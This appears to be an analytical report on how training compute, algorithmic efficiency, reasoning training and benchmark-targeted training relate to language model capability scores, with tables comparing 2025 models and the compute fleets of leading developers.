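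| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 2.1e25 | 33% |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 8.1e23 | 25% |
| DBRX | March 2024 | 2.6e24 | 30% |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 7.9e24 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 1.0e24 | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 7.9e24 | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8e25 | 51% |

The two Llama 3.1 models come closest here to a controlled experiment, since Meta released them together. The larger one used almost five times the compute and scored 6 points higher, compared with the 8 points Epoch's trend would predict. But Llama 3.1 70B beat Llama 3 70B, released three months earlier, by 7 points with the same recorded compute. On Epoch's trend, a gain of that size would take nearly four times the compute. DeepSeek-V2 beat GPT-4 by 9 points with about a twentieth of its compute, and beat DBRX, from the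 American company Databricks, by 12 points with less than half its compute.

Release date is the main problem with such comparisons. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a line fitted to scores against compute attributes the effect of both to compute. Suppose better methods add 5 points a year at fixed compute, and the models in a chart grow fivefold in compute each year. A tenfold increase then takes about 1.4 years, and about 7 points of the apparent gain from it come from better methods. Other factors make the effect of compute look smaller. Mistakes in the compute estimates scatter the points sideways and flatten the line, and so do recent small models that do unusually well. Denain notes that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 outperform older ones on both benchmarks. The 12-point figure therefore describes the models in the sample, and the effect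 of giving one developer ten times the compute could be larger or smaller.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) accounted for time directly in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They gathered about 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard and tested about 2,400 others, with releases up to March 2026. For each level of pre-training compute, they estimated a boundary, the score that only the best 2% of models exceed. An S-curve in the logarithm of compute fitted this boundary well on all six benchmarks. At 1e24 FLOP, the boundary was 42% on GPQA and 54% on MATH Level 5.

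The researchers then fitted the curve to the models of one period and checked it against the next. On GPQA and three other benchmarks, the share of new models above the boundary was within 2 percentage points of what the curve implied. On MATH Level 5, the boundary kept rising. In a separate fit for models with 13 billion parameters, it rose from 3% for the earliest releases to 94% for the latest. So scores on hard math depend heavily on when the model was trained, while scores on knowledge-heavy tests depend more on scale.

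This is some of the best evidence that the compute effect is more than a date effect, though each test looked only about three months ahead. The curve also held up on most tasks for the models the researchers tested later. Knowing compute improved the predictions only moderately. The average calibration error on new models was 2.2 points for the S-curve and 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. Liu and colleagues also found that compute leaves out useful information, since their score predictions improved by 3 to 28%, depending on the benchmark, when they added data mix and architecture to parameter and token counts.

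### Reasoning models

Almost all of this evidence concerns pre-training. Since late 2024, developers have also used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before they answer. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Such a model can score far higher than expected from its pre-training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, early reasoning models gained about as much on GPQA, MATH and a mock version of the AIME competition as they would have from ten times more pre-training compute.

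Compute for reinforcement learning seems to raise scores too, but there is little public evidence from leading models. OpenAI has said that o3 used ten times the training compute of o1, and Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* interprets this as compute for reasoning training. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1, so comparing their scores doesn't separate the effect of the extra compute from that of other improvements made in between.

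Controlled tests exist only for small models. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess, where small models can play reasonably well and a program can check every move. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games and taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. They then ran reinforcement learning on puzzles, testing 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning.

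Models with a lower loss after pre-training solved more chess puzzles after reinforcement learning. At the largest budgets, the rank correlation between loss and puzzle score was −0.99. With more pre-training, each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute also brought a larger gain. As the total budget grew, the best share to give to reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for the model with 20 million parameters. A billion-parameter model trained on math text showed the same link between pre-training and later gains. These results suggest that pre-training compute still matters for reasoning models, but the largest pre-training budget in the chess experiments was 6.5e19 FLOP, less than 1/500,000 of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B.

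It is less clear how far the gains from reinforcement learning continue. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares extrapolating them with a straight line in the logarithm of compute and with an S-curve that levels off. Both fit the early results about equally well. As training continued, a version of Alibaba's open model Qwen3 trained only on math stayed close to the straight line, while a version trained on math and code leveled off on several tests. The straight line increasingly overestimated the second version's scores. Predictions were most reliable for math tests and less so for coding and planning.

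Training compute still seems to matter when models get more run-time compute. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), models with more training compute scored higher at every run-time token budget, including on GPQA Diamond. The analysis compares the average of the ten best scores in each group of models, which favors groups with more models.

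For the strongest closed models, missing compute figures prevent even a rough fit. *10x more training compute 5x greater task length kind of*, a post on the forum LessWrong, related training compute to the length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by the research nonprofit METR. One participant in the discussion no longer considered the data relevant because of the missing figures. The remaining options were the GPT models up to GPT-4, which predate reasoning training, or open-weight models, which the participant had not tried.

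## How is algorithmic efficiency measured apart from compute?

DeepSeek-V2 beat GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond with about a twentieth of the compute, so something other than compute improved between the two. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, although the term covers more than algorithms. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also counts better data and training techniques. Researchers measure it by how much less compute is needed to reach the same capability. If the least compute needed fell from 1e25 FLOP last year to 2e24 FLOP this year, algorithmic efficiency rose fivefold. Published estimates of the yearly gain run from about threefold to about sixtyfold, largely because they measure different things.

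### Splitting capability into compute and everything else

To follow efficiency over several years, researchers need a measure of capability that doesn't saturate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that the score of model m on benchmark j follows an S-curve:

$$\text{score}(m,j) = \sigma\big(\alpha_j (C_m - D_j)\big)$$

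Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is a function whose output runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach on a different scale. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting is at 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year.

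The researchers then related capability to training compute F:

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b_m$$

The slope k is what a model gains from more compute, and b is the capability it has beyond what its compute accounts for. Solving for compute gives

$$F_m = \exp\left(\frac{C_m - b_m}{k}\right)$$

If b rises by Δb, the compute required for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The paper's central values are k = 0.168 and a rise in b of 0.297 a year. The yearly factor is therefore exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9, so each year a given capability takes about a sixth as much compute as the year before.

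By these values, ten times the compute adds 0.168 × 2.30, or 0.39 units, to a model's score, and a year of better methods adds 0.30. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the two models that fix the ECI scale, are 0.84 units apart in the paper and 20 points apart on the ECI, so a tenfold increase in compute corresponds to about 9 ECI points and a year of better methods to about 7.

### Why the slope has to come from families

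The calculation needs a value for k, but fitting a single line through all the models on a chart gives the wrong one. Suppose k is 0.168, b rises by 0.30 a year, and every developer multiplies its compute by five each year. Capability then rises by 0.27 a year from compute and 0.30 from methods. The slope of a line fitted to these models reflects the whole 0.57 rise, so it is 0.35, more than twice the true k. Anyone who used that slope to calculate b would find no improvement in methods.

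Models in the same family share a recipe, so b should be the same for all of them and the slope should reflect compute alone. Ho and colleagues had enough data for three families of four models each. They estimated k in each family, averaged the results, and used the average to calculate b for other models with known training compute. They left out models they knew to be distilled (trained on the outputs of a larger model). The 0.297 is the yearly rise in b among models that set a new capability record when they came out.

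The researchers also tried the shortcuts, which gave estimates that differ sevenfold on much the same data. When they fitted one line to all models, k rose to 0.22 and the yearly saving fell to 2.7-fold, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 6.5. When they added release date to the regression as a second variable, the saving was 20-fold, with an interval from 7 to 40. That regression can't reliably separate the two causes either, because compute and date rise together.

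### From no gain to fifty times a year

The estimate that uses families depends heavily on which family supplies the slope.

| Family that supplies k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly saving of compute (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2–10×) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1–10×) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7–50×) |
| Average | 0.168 | 0.297 | 6× |

A small k raises the estimate in two ways. Compute explains less of the observed progress, so b has to grow faster, and each unit of b is equivalent to more compute. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 has the lowest slope. They are more suspicious of it than of the others but found no strong reason to drop it.

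The paper gives an overall range of 1 to 50 times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a later review by Anson Ho, the paper's first author, lists it as 2 to 50. A factor of 1 would mean that methods did not improve at all. The range spans the three intervals in the table, so it isn't a confidence interval around the sixfold figure. Each interval accounts only for the scatter of b around its trend over time and treats that family's k as exact. The result therefore depends mostly on twelve Llama models.

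Two variants in the same paper give results close to the central figure. Keeping distilled models in the data adds a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and gives a fivefold saving. Following the models with the highest b at each date, rather than the most capable ones, gives a ninefold saving, with a range of 3 to 40.

### Rival estimates

The threefold figure that many forecasts use comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 and measured capability by prediction error on standard collections of text, without benchmark questions. They started from the scaling law for loss, treated better methods as multiplying parameters and training tokens by a factor that grows exponentially with time, and estimated its growth rate. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 90%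 interval of 2 to 22 months. This means the compute needed fell about 2.8 times per year, with an interval of 1.5 to 64. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives 8.4 months for the same work, with a much narrower interval of 4.5 to 14.3. According to Epoch AI's review, the wider interval came from updated data.

If the 2024 estimate held from 2014 to 2023, better pre-training methods were equivalent to using about 22,000 times more compute, while actual compute grew about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, compute would account for nearly 60% of the combined growth. Ho and colleagues observed no gain as large as 22,000-fold in their data, and they warn that gains at one scale may not carry over to another.

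MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher numbers. It estimates how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. For each of 13 score levels on the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, it fits a line through the first model to reach that level and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The median level gives a 16-fold drop per year. A weighted average, with weights the analyst chose by judgment, gives 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title. After considering other work, the analyst estimates about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

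Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, so the MIRI figure should be higher. A follower knows that the goal is reachable, may learn how the leader got there, and can train on the leader's outputs. The MIRI analysis also includes post-training, which the 2024 estimate leaves out.

The estimated saving still varies worryingly between levels, at almost 30,000-fold a year for 45 points and twofold for 50. At 45 points, the line starts with xAI's Grok 3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less estimated compute, but training methods did not improve that much in a week. When Ho and colleagues tried a similar approach in an appendix to the Rosetta Stone paper, they got results from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10, and judged the method unreliable. The MIRI analyst replied that the appendix used more models than the twelve used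 for k.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, made the most detailed criticism in the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He first argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, both thought to use compute inefficiently, drove the result, but withdrew this after a rerun without them gave estimates of 16-fold and 44-fold. He still objected that a method with such scattered results is unreliable, though he agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up progress. Shah and the analyst then forecast how much less compute a model would need in September 2026 to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released a year earlier. Shah's forecast implies a 13-fold reduction and the analyst's a 20-fold reduction.

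| Estimate | What the researchers compared | Yearly saving | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Prediction error, pre-training only, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark capability of record-setting models, mostly since 2023 | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI, 2025 | Cheapest models at each score level, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60× | 2–200× around the analyst's own 20× |
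| Epoch AI, 2026 | Ho's judgment, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |

Two other estimates also put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about three- or fourfold a year. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that the price of reaching a given GPQA Diamond score with open-weight models fell about 3.2-fold a year beyond what cheaper hardware explains. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because prices mainly track the cost of running a model, while the other estimates track the cost of training it.

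*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates efficiency gains common to all developers from the efficiency of each one, and finds much slower progress in the shared methods. Those methods improved 7.5-fold while frontier training compute grew almost 5,000-fold. At the threefold annual rate, a 7.5-fold gain would take less than two years, but the compute growth would take more than five years even at fivefold a year. Developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed for the same capability. The paper concludes that compute drives progress at the frontier, and that better methods mostly help developers fit a given capability into smaller, cheaper models.

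The split matters because the 2024 estimate assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction and that true growth might be up to nine times slower. In his review, Ho calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", but he still thinks efficiency probably improves severalfold a year, because different approaches all show rapid progress.

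### Methods that work better at scale

All these estimates assume that a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor for small and large training runs. In the Rosetta Stone model, this means that b changes and k stays the same. If new methods raise k instead, they help the largest training runs most.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with old and new methods and compared their losses. At 1e15 FLOP, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to reach the same loss as an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modeling before transformers. At 3e16 FLOP, it needed 26 times less. Extrapolated to 1e23 FLOP, the gain exceeds 20,000-fold, or about 2.2-fold a year.

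Most of the efficiency gain came from switching from LSTMs to transformers and from Hoffmann and colleagues' rule for balancing parameters and training tokens. The remaining improvements added little, and the experiments showed that combining improvements can give less than the product of their separate gains. The evidence is thin at larger scales, where it matters most, because the largest runs used about 1e18 FLOP and the results are extrapolated over another five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out post-training, and the estimated effect of better data came from earlier literature.

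If the pattern holds for today's models, some of the gains that the estimates attribute to better methods come from having more compute. A developer with a tenth of its rival's compute could copy all of the rival's methods and still benefit less from them. Ho and colleagues could not check this in the Rosetta Stone paper because they had too few frontier models at widely different scales.

### Better models or better test-takers?

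Newer models might beat older ones of equal compute only because their developers trained them to answer exam-style questions, which would raise b just as a real gain in training efficiency would. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) found strong evidence for this explanation. Developers can do this without seeing the test questions, by adding question-and-answer data to pre-training or choosing the mix of text that gives the best benchmark results. The paper does not claim that developers trained on the test questions themselves.

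One study split 56 open base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, into those released before and after November 2023, around when technical reports began to mention training on tasks like those in the benchmarks. At equal pre-training compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. This improved the older models a great deal and the newer ones only a little, so the newer models' advantage fell to half a point on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from zero.

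Two further experiments support this reading. In the first, fine-tuning only the older models recreated the original gaps, at 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. The second changed the question format. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, usually count the continuation to which a model assigns the highest probability as its answer, and newer models had no advantage in that format. When the model had to pick from a list of options, as on MMLU, the newer models led by 12 and 11 points. Memorized questions can't explain this, because the questions were the same in both formats. On MMLU itself, the gap shrank from 7 points to under 1 when the researchers removed the list of options.

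The researchers measured the gain in efficiency as the area between two curves, one showing the best score at each level of compute among the older models and the other showing the best among all models. After the common fine-tuning, this area was about a sixth of its former size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K. Differences between model families also shrank. Before the fine-tuning, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 was clearly better than Llama 2 at equal compute, and Pythia, an open research family, scored no better than chance. Afterwards the three had very similar curves.

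The researchers report similar results on five more benchmarks, including GPQA and MATH Level 5, and on 36 models already tuned for instructions or chat. But the finding covers models from 2022 to 2024, before reasoning training became common, and only open ones with a known number of training tokens, so it can't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic had better methods than their rivals. One improvement remained after the adjustment. Llama 3 8B nearly matched Llama 2 70B after similar pre-training compute, and it is much cheaper to run because it has a ninth of the parameters. An estimate based only on training compute doesn't count that saving.

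Ho and colleagues cite this work and tested the Rosetta Stone scores for a related problem, benchmark gaming. Using only benchmarks from 2024 or later, they compared those on which a major developer had published a score with those on which none had. Estimated model capability was 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks with published scores. Random splits of the benchmarks often gave gaps about as large (p-values averaged 0.22), so they found no significant evidence of gaming.

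This answers only part of the objection. At k = 0.168, a gap of 0.12 units corresponds to a twofold difference in compute, or 40% of a year's growth in b, so the test could have missed an effect large enough to matter. The test also checks whether models do better on particular benchmarks, whereas Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a general skill at a format. In their experiments, practice on other multiple-choice tests carried over to ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, so such practice could also raise scores on tests that no developer reports. However, the tests without published scores include a factory-building video game and a computer-aided design task, where skill at multiple-choice questions should help very little.

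The disagreement is also partly about definitions. Someone who wants a question answered doesn't care whether the model improved through a new architecture or practice questions, and Epoch AI counts both as progress. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues themselves regard training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. But their common fine-tuning used 30 million to 200 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with pre-training, so any competitor could do the same. An advantage in b that comes from this kind of practice is therefore a poor sign of lasting technical superiority.

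One example in Ho's review has this weakness. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b scored far higher on MMLU than GPT-3 with about the same training compute, which implies that algorithmic efficiency grew two to five times a year. But MMLU is one of the two benchmarks on which the shared fine-tuning removed the newer models' advantage.

### What else ends up in b

Since b is the part of the score that compute doesn't explain, it includes the effect of every other influence on the score and of every error in the compute figure. The slope k can be used to calculate the size of some of these effects. The table gives the spurious rise in b that each of four hypothetical errors would cause at k = 0.168.

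| What the compute figure gets wrong | Rise in b | Equivalent years of better methods |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training took as much compute as pre-training, and nobody counted it | 0.12 | 0.4 |
| The estimate is three times too low | 0.18 | 0.6 |
| The estimate is ten times too low | 0.39 | 1.3 |
| The model learned from a larger one and took 3% of its compute | 0.59 | 2.0 |

The figure in the last row comes from DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the capabilities of the original BERT for 3% of the training compute. Whoever trains the small model saves compute, but only because someone else trained the large one. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out, which works only if developers disclose the distillation, and they often don't. Even a record-setting model could be affected. The researchers think, for example, that OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5.

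Better data may be the largest legitimate part of b. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved tenfold a year, the newer model's methods would be about a million times more efficient. In his review, Ho doubts that architecture alone could explain such a gain, because the two models' architectures are still fairly similar. Over the same years, developers moved from raw web text to heavily filtered and often synthetic data, some of it aimed at the tasks they wanted models to do well. Ho thinks most of the measured progress may come from this change in data, though he isn't sure the numbers add up.

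Run-time compute affects measures of training efficiency because it can raise benchmark scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gets 41 points on the Artificial Analysis index when it answers directly and 50 when it reasons first, though outsiders record the same training compute for both. The MIRI analysis uses each model's highest reasoning setting, so later models look more efficient in training partly because they use more compute on each answer. It compares Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out seven and a half months later, took about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. The newer model also costs more to run on the same benchmarks, because it writes far longer answers. Extra reasoning doesn't fully explain the efficiency gain, though, since the two base models performed about equally well.

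Errors in compute estimates most affect methods that look for the model trained with the least compute at each capability level, because underestimating a model's compute makes it more likely to be selected. Early versions of the MIRI analysis put efficiency gains at about 200-fold a year, until the analyst corrected a few of Epoch's compute figures, including those for Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B. The Rosetta Stone method is less sensitive to such errors. If every estimate were a third of the true value, b would be too high by the same amount for all models and its yearly growth would not change, so an error distorts the trend only if it grows or shrinks over time.

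That protection disappears when comparing two developers in the same year. Ho and colleagues put GPT-5 at 2.65 and Grok 4, released a month earlier, at 2.51, and they estimate that GPT-5 took about a fifth of the training compute. At k = 0.168, the difference in compute is worth 0.27 units, so GPT-5's b is about 0.41 higher, equal to well over a year of progress in methods. OpenAI may have had much better methods than xAI. But the same gap in b could also arise because xAI put an unusually large amount of compute into Grok 4's reinforcement learning, which may have returned less per FLOP than pre-training, or because either compute estimate is off by a factor of several.

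## Do the developers with the most compute rank highest?

Developers with more compute mostly rank higher, but the relationship is weak for individual models. At the end of 2025, the five American developers with the largest compute fleets ranked in almost the same order by compute as on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among that year's large models, those with more training compute scored only slightly higher. Both correlations are this report's own calculations from Epoch AI's figures, not results Epoch has published.

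### Twelve models from 2025

Epoch AI's table of models up to June 2026 has scores for most leading models but training-compute figures for few of those released after mid-2025, so 2025 is the last year with enough large models to compare. The twelve below are general-purpose models from that year that have both figures. The list includes at most two models per developer and leaves out smaller sister models.

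| Model | Released in 2025 | Training compute (FLOP) | Place by compute | ECI | Place by ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July | 5.0e26 | 1 | 147.1 | 2 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February | 3.8e26 | 2 | 137.6 | 11 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February | 3.5e26 | 3 | 139.1 | 10 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August | 6.6e25 | 4 | 150.0 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February | 3.3e25 | 5 | 141.8 | 8 |
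| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September | 1.5e25 | 6 | 144.2 | 6 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | July | 4.8e24 | 7 | 145.0 | 5 |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | December | 4.4e24 | 8 | 143.8 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December | 4.2e24 | 9.5 | 146.6 | 3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November | 4.2e24 | 9.5 | 146.1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January | 3.5e24 | 11 | 139.7 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | April | 2.2e24 | 12 | 133.0 | 12 |

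The rank correlation is 0.19. With twelve models, chance alone often produces a value that far from zero. Choosing the models also involved some judgment. For example, using DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 instead of the January original lowers the correlation to 0.15.

Adding seven more 2025 models from the same table (gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.6, the April version of Qwen3-235B, the May version of R1, the March version of DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 27B) raises the coefficient to 0.44. Most of the added models took little compute and scored below the average of the original twelve, as one would expect if compute matters.

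Another rule keeps only each developer's highest-scoring model among those nineteen, which leaves nine models and a coefficient of 0.66. Google's only entry is the small open-weight Gemma 3 27B, because its Gemini models have no compute figures, and without Google the coefficient falls to 0.54. This rule raises the coefficient mainly because it removes GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which used very large amounts of compute and which their developers soon surpassed with other models.

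GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 also account for most of the disagreement between compute and score in the original set of twelve models. In 31 pairs of those models, one used more than ten times as much compute as the other. The model with more compute scored higher in 17 of those pairs. In the other 14, the model with more compute was GPT-4.5 or Grok 3.

### Five developers

The second comparison pairs each developer's fleet at the end of 2025 with the highest ECI score that any of its models had reached by a given date. The fleet figures are Epoch AI's median estimates, in millions of H100-equivalents.

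| Developer | Fleet, December 2025 | Best ECI, December 2025 | Place | Best ECI, June 2026 | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 154.7 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 1 | 161.3 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 153.4 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 2 | 155.1 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 3 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 149.6 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 3 | 161.0 (Claude Fable 5) | 2 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 133.0 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 5 | 154.6 (Muse Spark) | 4 |
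| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 147.1 (Grok 4) | 4 | 148.9 (Grok 4.3 Beta) | 5 |

The rank correlation is 0.9 on both dates. In December 2025, Meta and SpaceXAI were the only pair out of order. By June 2026 they had swapped places, and the only pair out of order was Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Five developers can be ranked in 120 ways, and five of those rankings give a coefficient of 0.9 or more, so chance would produce this much agreement about one time in 24.

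OpenAI ranked first in June because of GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more run-time compute than the standard GPT-5.5. The standard model scored 158.6, which would put OpenAI behind Anthropic and lower the June coefficient to 0.7. The December result would stay the same, because the standard GPT-5.2 was 0.3 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro.

The compute and score rankings agreed less at the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had the largest fleet, followed by OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and xAI. By score, OpenAI was first with o1 (142.7), followed by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (136.3), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (134.3), xAI's Grok-2 (130.8) and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B (127.5). The rank correlation is 0.6. It would fall to 0.3 if Google and Anthropic changed places by score, which is possible because the Gemini score is for a January 2025 version. It would rise to 0.8 if Meta's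 larger Llama 3.1 405B scored above Grok-2. The fleet estimates for Meta, Anthropic and xAI are also too close to rank reliably.

The test can be only partly repeated for later dates, because Epoch has not estimated all five developers' fleets for any date after December 2025. In the September 2026 standings in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Anthropic's best model, the same order as in June. Anthropic took the lead in November with Claude Fable 5.2. If Google was then third, and Meta and SpaceXAI were still fourth and fifth, the coefficient against the December 2025 fleets would be 0.7. If Anthropic's fleet had by then overtaken Google DeepMind's, the coefficient would be 0.9.

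The coefficient also depends on which developers are included. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers these five because Epoch believes they had more compute than any other developer, which leaves out companies that do well with less. By June 2026, four Chinese companies had passed SpaceXAI's 148.9: Alibaba (153.2), Z.ai (152.7), Moonshot (151.4) and DeepSeek (149.7). No comparable estimates exist for their fleets, but if Epoch is right, all four are smaller than SpaceXAI's. Adding them lowers the June coefficient to between 0.65 and 0.82 and the December coefficient to between 0.58 and 0.75, depending on how the four fleets rank by size.

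These nine-developer figures are a fairer summary than 0.9, but they are still well above 0.19. The difference has several causes, and a narrow range of compute, the usual explanation, is not the main one.

### When a narrow range hides an effect

If all the models in a comparison used nearly the same amount of compute, compute can't explain much of the difference between their scores, however strong its effect. Statisticians call this range restriction. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds k points, the logarithm of compute has a standard deviation of σ across the sample, and everything else that affects scores has a standard deviation of s. If the two influences are independent, the ordinary correlation between compute and score is

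$$r = \frac{k\sigma}{\sqrt{k^2\sigma^2 + s^2}}$$

The estimates of algorithmic efficiency by Ho and colleagues imply a k of about 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute. If s is 5 points, an invented but plausible value, the correlation is 0.87 when σ is 1, meaning that models typically differ in compute by an order of magnitude or more. With the same k, the correlation falls to 0.67 when σ is 0.5 and 0.18 when σ is 0.1.

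Five of the twelve models, Qwen3-235B, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2 Thinking and R1, took an estimated 3.5e24 to 4.8e24 FLOP to train. That difference in compute corresponds to a little over one ECI point, but their scores differ by up to seven. Four of the five estimates are labeled "Likely", which allows an error of up to tenfold, so the true order of these models by compute is unknown.

The twelve models as a group cover a wide range of compute, though. Grok 4 took about 230 times as much as Llama 4 Maverick, and σ for the whole set is about 0.9, so the formula would give a correlation of about 0.85. The actual correlation is 0.19, and range restriction in compute can't explain the gap. It can't explain the stronger result for developers either, because OpenAI's fleet was less than three times the size of SpaceXAI's.

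The formula fails here because it wrongly assumes independence. At 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, compute alone would give the twelve scores a standard deviation of about 8 points, but the actual figure is under 5. Something else must have helped the models with less compute more than those with a lot.

Part of the reason is how models get into such a list. A developer with a small training budget attracts attention only if its model does well, while expensive models get in regardless of how they do. A list of prominent models therefore contains few low-budget models that scored poorly. This narrows the range of scores, which weakens the correlation much as a narrow range of compute does.

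The tests may also partly explain the low correlation. The six models with the least compute in the table are all open-weight, and Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimize for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the ECI overstates these models' ability, and the true correlation between compute and capability is higher than 0.19.

### Eleven months in one sample

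Release dates also matter, because methods improved for everyone between January and December 2025, when the twelve models came out. The rank correlation between a model's release date and its ECI score is 0.59, compared with 0.19 for compute. Later models also tended to have less compute (a correlation of −0.21), because the high-compute GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 came out in February and three low-compute Chinese models came out in November and December. The effects of compute and release date therefore partly canceled out. A partial correlation, which removes the effect of release order from both rankings, raises the correlation between compute and score to about 0.40.

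Dates explain only some of the anomalies. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 7.6 points more than Grok 3 with about one eightieth of the compute. At 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, Grok 3 should have been about 17 points ahead, which leaves a gap of roughly 25 points to explain. Nine and a half months of better methods, at about 7 points a year, account for 5 to 6 of those points. Reasoning training helped the early reasoning models about as much as ten times more pre-training compute, so it would add another 9 points, though the yearly figure already includes some of that gain. That leaves at least 10 points to be explained by differences in methods, errors in the compute estimates and tuning for benchmarks.

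The comparison by developer avoids the problem of dates because it uses only the best model each company had at one moment. If a company released a disappointing model in February and a better one in August, only the second counts. Using only each company's best model accounts for much of the gap between the two results. In the comparison by model, the same rule raises the coefficient from 0.44 to 0.66 for the set of nineteen and from 0.19 to 0.54 for the original twelve.

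### Experiments cost more than final runs

Fleet size might also predict rankings better than training-run size because a larger fleet allows more experiments. Most of a developer's research compute goes to finding out what works, and a developer that runs more experiments may end up with better methods. Those methods could raise its scores without a larger final run.

OpenAI's two models in the table fit this account. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT generation, and that GPT-5 broke the pattern. By Epoch's estimates, GPT-5 used about a sixth of GPT-4.5's training compute and scored 12 points higher. OpenAI's total compute grew more than fourfold in 2025, while the compute used to train its flagship model fell.

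Epoch AI got its figure of about a tenth for OpenAI's final runs in 2024 by dividing their estimated cost by an estimate of total R&D compute spending. The total came from press reports that OpenAI had spent $3 billion on training compute and recorded $1 billion for research compute, a cost its accounts spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which makes the research bill $2 billion and the total $5 billion.

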